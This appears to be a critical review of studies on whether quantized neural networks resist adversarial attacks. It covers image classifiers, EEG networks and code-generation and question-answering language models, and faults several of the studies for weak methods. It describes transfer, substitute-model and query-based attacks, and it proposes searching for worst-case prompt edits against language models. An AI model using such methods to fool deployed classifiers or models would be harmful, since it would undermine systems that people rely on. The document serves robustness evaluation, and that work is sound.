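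Costa and Pinto attacked the quantized networks directly, using only the networks' outputs. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with a perturbation budget of 0.015 left the full-precision network with 6.1% accuracy, the 16-bit one with 16.4% and the 8-bit one with 82.3%. ZOO reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 24.7% and had no effect on the 8-bit one. They conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, because images lie farther from these networks' decision boundaries.

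Their transfer tests contradict this. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit networks, including on images crafted against the full-precision versions.

| Attack | Crafted on | CIFAR-10 | People | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| ZOO | 8-bit network | 87.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Square Attack | 8-bit network | 82.3% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| Square Attack | Full-precision network | 29.9% | 67.7% | 59.9% |
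| AutoAttack | Full-precision network | 9.8% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

AutoAttack had a smaller perturbation budget than Square Attack, only 0.004 on CIFAR-10. The direct Square Attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 72% of the images in that dataset. Costa and Pinto recognize this as gradient masking but keep their conclusion.

The attack settings are a likely reason for the misses. Costa and Pinto tuned each attack on the full-precision network and reused the settings on the quantized ones. They limited Square Attack to 1,000 queries per image, a fifth of its limit in AutoAttack. Square Attack can also stall when small changes to the input leave the output the same.

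The evidence about decision boundaries has the same weakness. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, fooled the full-precision and 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks about equally often, but it needed an average Euclidean change of 1.38 for the 8-bit network, compared with 0.19 at full precision. The larger distance shows only that the attack found no closer adversarial examples. AutoAttack lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 78 points with Euclidean changes of at most about 0.22, so most images lie much closer to a boundary than 1.38.

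Rounding stopped some very small transferred perturbations. DeepFool changed a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 0.4 brightness levels and left the 8-bit network with 78.4% accuracy. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changed pixels by about 1.2 levels reduced the network's accuracy to 5.6%. One would expect this difference if the device rounds its input to whole brightness levels. An attacker can get around the rounding with a slightly larger change that is still invisible.

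Costa and Pinto also tested defenses and found that feature squeezing raised the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the transferred AutoAttack images from 9.8% to 70.6%. But they crafted those images against undefended networks, so the result is weak evidence of how well squeezing would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### Attacking a copy of the network

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that such tests reused attacks designed for full-precision networks and so made quantized hardware look safer than it is. Their attacker has brief physical access to a device, can feed it images in place of the camera's, and sees only the predicted label. The attack has three steps:

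1. Send the device 50,000 images and record its answers.
2. Train a larger full-precision network to give the same answers.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on this copy with a budget of 8/255, and show the resulting images to the device.

The copies' predictions matched those of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network on about 83% of images, which was enough for many attacks to transfer. PGD lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

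Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, because existing attacks do better than theirs against full-precision networks. But their attack also lowered the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%. The two networks are about equally vulnerable to it, so they probably share the weakness. The method isn't specific to quantization either, since Papernot and colleagues attacked MNIST networks through a substitute model in 2016.

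Huckelberry and colleagues report an advantage of more than 20 points over earlier attacks that use class probabilities, but the comparison isn't fair. They took the earlier figures from Costa and Pinto, whose Square Attack had half the per-pixel budget of Huckelberry's attack. The transferred AutoAttack did far more damage with an eighth of that budget, although its attacker had the original full-precision network.

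The attack's advantage is that it needs only labels and can use the same 50,000 queries for all images. Those queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller. Square Attack uses 1,000 queries per image, so it needs fewer in total if the attacker wants to alter fewer than 50 images, but it requires class probabilities.

The attack was less effective against the network that detects people. PGD lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%, and FGSM lowered it to 73.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that networks with only two classes are harder to fool. It seems more likely that the attack was weak because it relied on a poor copy of the network, since the copies were only about 70% accurate and Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack had reduced a similar 8-bit network's accuracy to 2.2%.

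### A direct test on brain signals

Costa and Pinto ruled out direct white-box attacks because they couldn't compute exact gradients for their integer networks. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) avoid this problem by simulating 8-bit rounding in software that can supply gradients. Their two networks use electrical brain signals (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The table shows average accuracy for nine people under PGD with 20 steps and five random starts.

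| Network | Precision | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8 bits, trained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Rounding changed accuracy under attack by only about 0.3 points, and the results show none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Examples crafted on the full-precision EEGNet left the 8-bit version with 22.78% accuracy, slightly more than the direct attack did, as expected without masking. PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at every perturbation budget.

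The gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit EEGNets had a cosine similarity of 0.998, but Costa and Pinto report 0.00 on CIFAR-10, even between full-precision and 16-bit networks. That is hard to believe, because AutoAttack examples made on their full-precision network lowered the 16-bit network's accuracy almost as much (to 8.0%, compared with 7.1%). Their measurement may have failed because the gradients had vanished.

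Rehman and Shafique also ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices. Its predictions matched the simulation's 95% to 98% of the time, for both clean and attacked signals. Some layers ran at full precision on the device, so this wasn't a purely 8-bit test. But the close match supports using a simulated network to attack a real one, which evaluators could also try on microcontrollers.

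### What changes for language models

A language model's input is text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts to numbers by looking up each token in a table. Rounding can't remove a small change to this input, because changing even one letter usually produces different tokens. The perturbation budget therefore limits edits to the text, such as by allowing at most five changed letters or allowing words to be replaced only with synonyms.

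Developers also usually round only the weights, and only after training, so the model's gradients remain usable. Any gain in robustness has to come from the small change that rounding makes to the function the model computes.

### Edited prompts for code generation

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, report that quantized language models are often more robust than the originals when writing code. They tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion weights, from the Llama, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families, and quantized them to 8 and 4 bits. They edited the English part of each programming task in three ways:

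- They changed up to five random letters to capitals.
- They replaced random words with synonyms, each with a probability of 15%.
- They translated the text into German and back.

For each model, they measured the share of problems for which the first program it wrote passed all the tests. They then divided the drop in the original model's share after the edits by the drop in the quantized model's share. If the original falls from 60% to 50% and the quantized version from 58% to 53%, the ratio is 10/5 = 2. A ratio above 1 means the quantized model's share dropped less.

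The quantized model did better in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with the rest tied. If neither version had a real advantage, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this because many comparisons reuse the same problems with additional tests.

The result also depends on the problem set. The quantized model did better in 43 of 72 comparisons on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, but in only 22 of 54 on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. The paper's conclusion gives the overall share as 59.72%, which is 43 out of 72 and so apparently covers only MBPP.

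Many of the ratios are probably based on a handful of problems each. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the published ratios include 0.714 and 0.111, which look like 5/7 and 1/9. A few different answers could easily reverse such a result. Fang and colleagues found that quantization tended to help models with 1 to 3 billion weights, while models with more than 7 billion often did better in their original form. This pattern is uncertain too, because it has exceptions such as the 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which did better after quantization in every MBPP comparison.

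### The regularization explanation

Fang and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as noise in the weights and so regularizes the model. But regularization normally works during training, when the model can adapt to it. These models were rounded after training, so the rounding could not have led them to learn more robust features.

A second experiment gives uncertain support for the explanation. When Fang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, most quantized models tolerated more of it than the originals. However, their code added noise only to parameters that can receive gradients. In the software library they used, quantized weights normally can't, so the noise may have reached only the unquantized parts of those models.

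### Typos, slang and emoji

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with question answering in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights to between 2 and 8 bits, and applied 15 kinds of random edits, including typos, swapped words, slang, emoji and words translated into other languages.

At full precision, the 8-billion-weight model answered 69.1% of trivia questions correctly without these edits, 51.9% with light edits and 28.3% with heavy ones. Its 4-bit versions were about as accurate under the same edits.

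The paper nevertheless concludes that quantization enhances robustness to natural edits. The improvement it reports is mainly in how well a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the model makes fewer mistakes.

Ayadi and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of memory, 4-bit models were the most accurate on edited input. This is partly because a 4-bit model can fit four times as many weights as a 16-bit model in the same space. Someone with limited memory may therefore get better results on messy input from a large 4-bit model than from a small full-precision one. At 2 bits, the damage from rounding outweighed the benefit of extra weights.

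Small differences between models' scores need careful interpretation, because wording alone can change the scores. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark that doesn't involve quantization, found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and sometimes improved the results. When an edit helps one version of a model and hurts the other, Fang and colleagues' ratio becomes negative, so they report only which version did better.

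### Edits chosen without a target

Neither Fang and colleagues nor Ayadi and colleagues chose their edits to fool a particular model. Fang and colleagues call theirs adversarial attacks, but they generated them at random and gave the same ones to both versions. The results measure how well a model copes with ordinary variation in wording, much as tests with random noise do for an image classifier. They don't show poor transfer, because nobody optimized the edits against the original model.

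An attacker would search for the worst permitted edit. There are about 24 million ways to capitalize five letters in a prompt with 80 letters, and Fang and colleagues tried one. A quantized model that solves the problem after that edit may still fail after many of the others.

A fair test would run a separate search against each version of the model, with the same rules and number of queries, and count a problem as solved only if the model answers it correctly after every edit tried. The search could use the quantized model's gradients to find promising word changes, then run the model on the edited prompts to see which ones cause errors. The test should also try the edits that fooled the original model on the quantized version, since some may fool it even if the direct search misses them.
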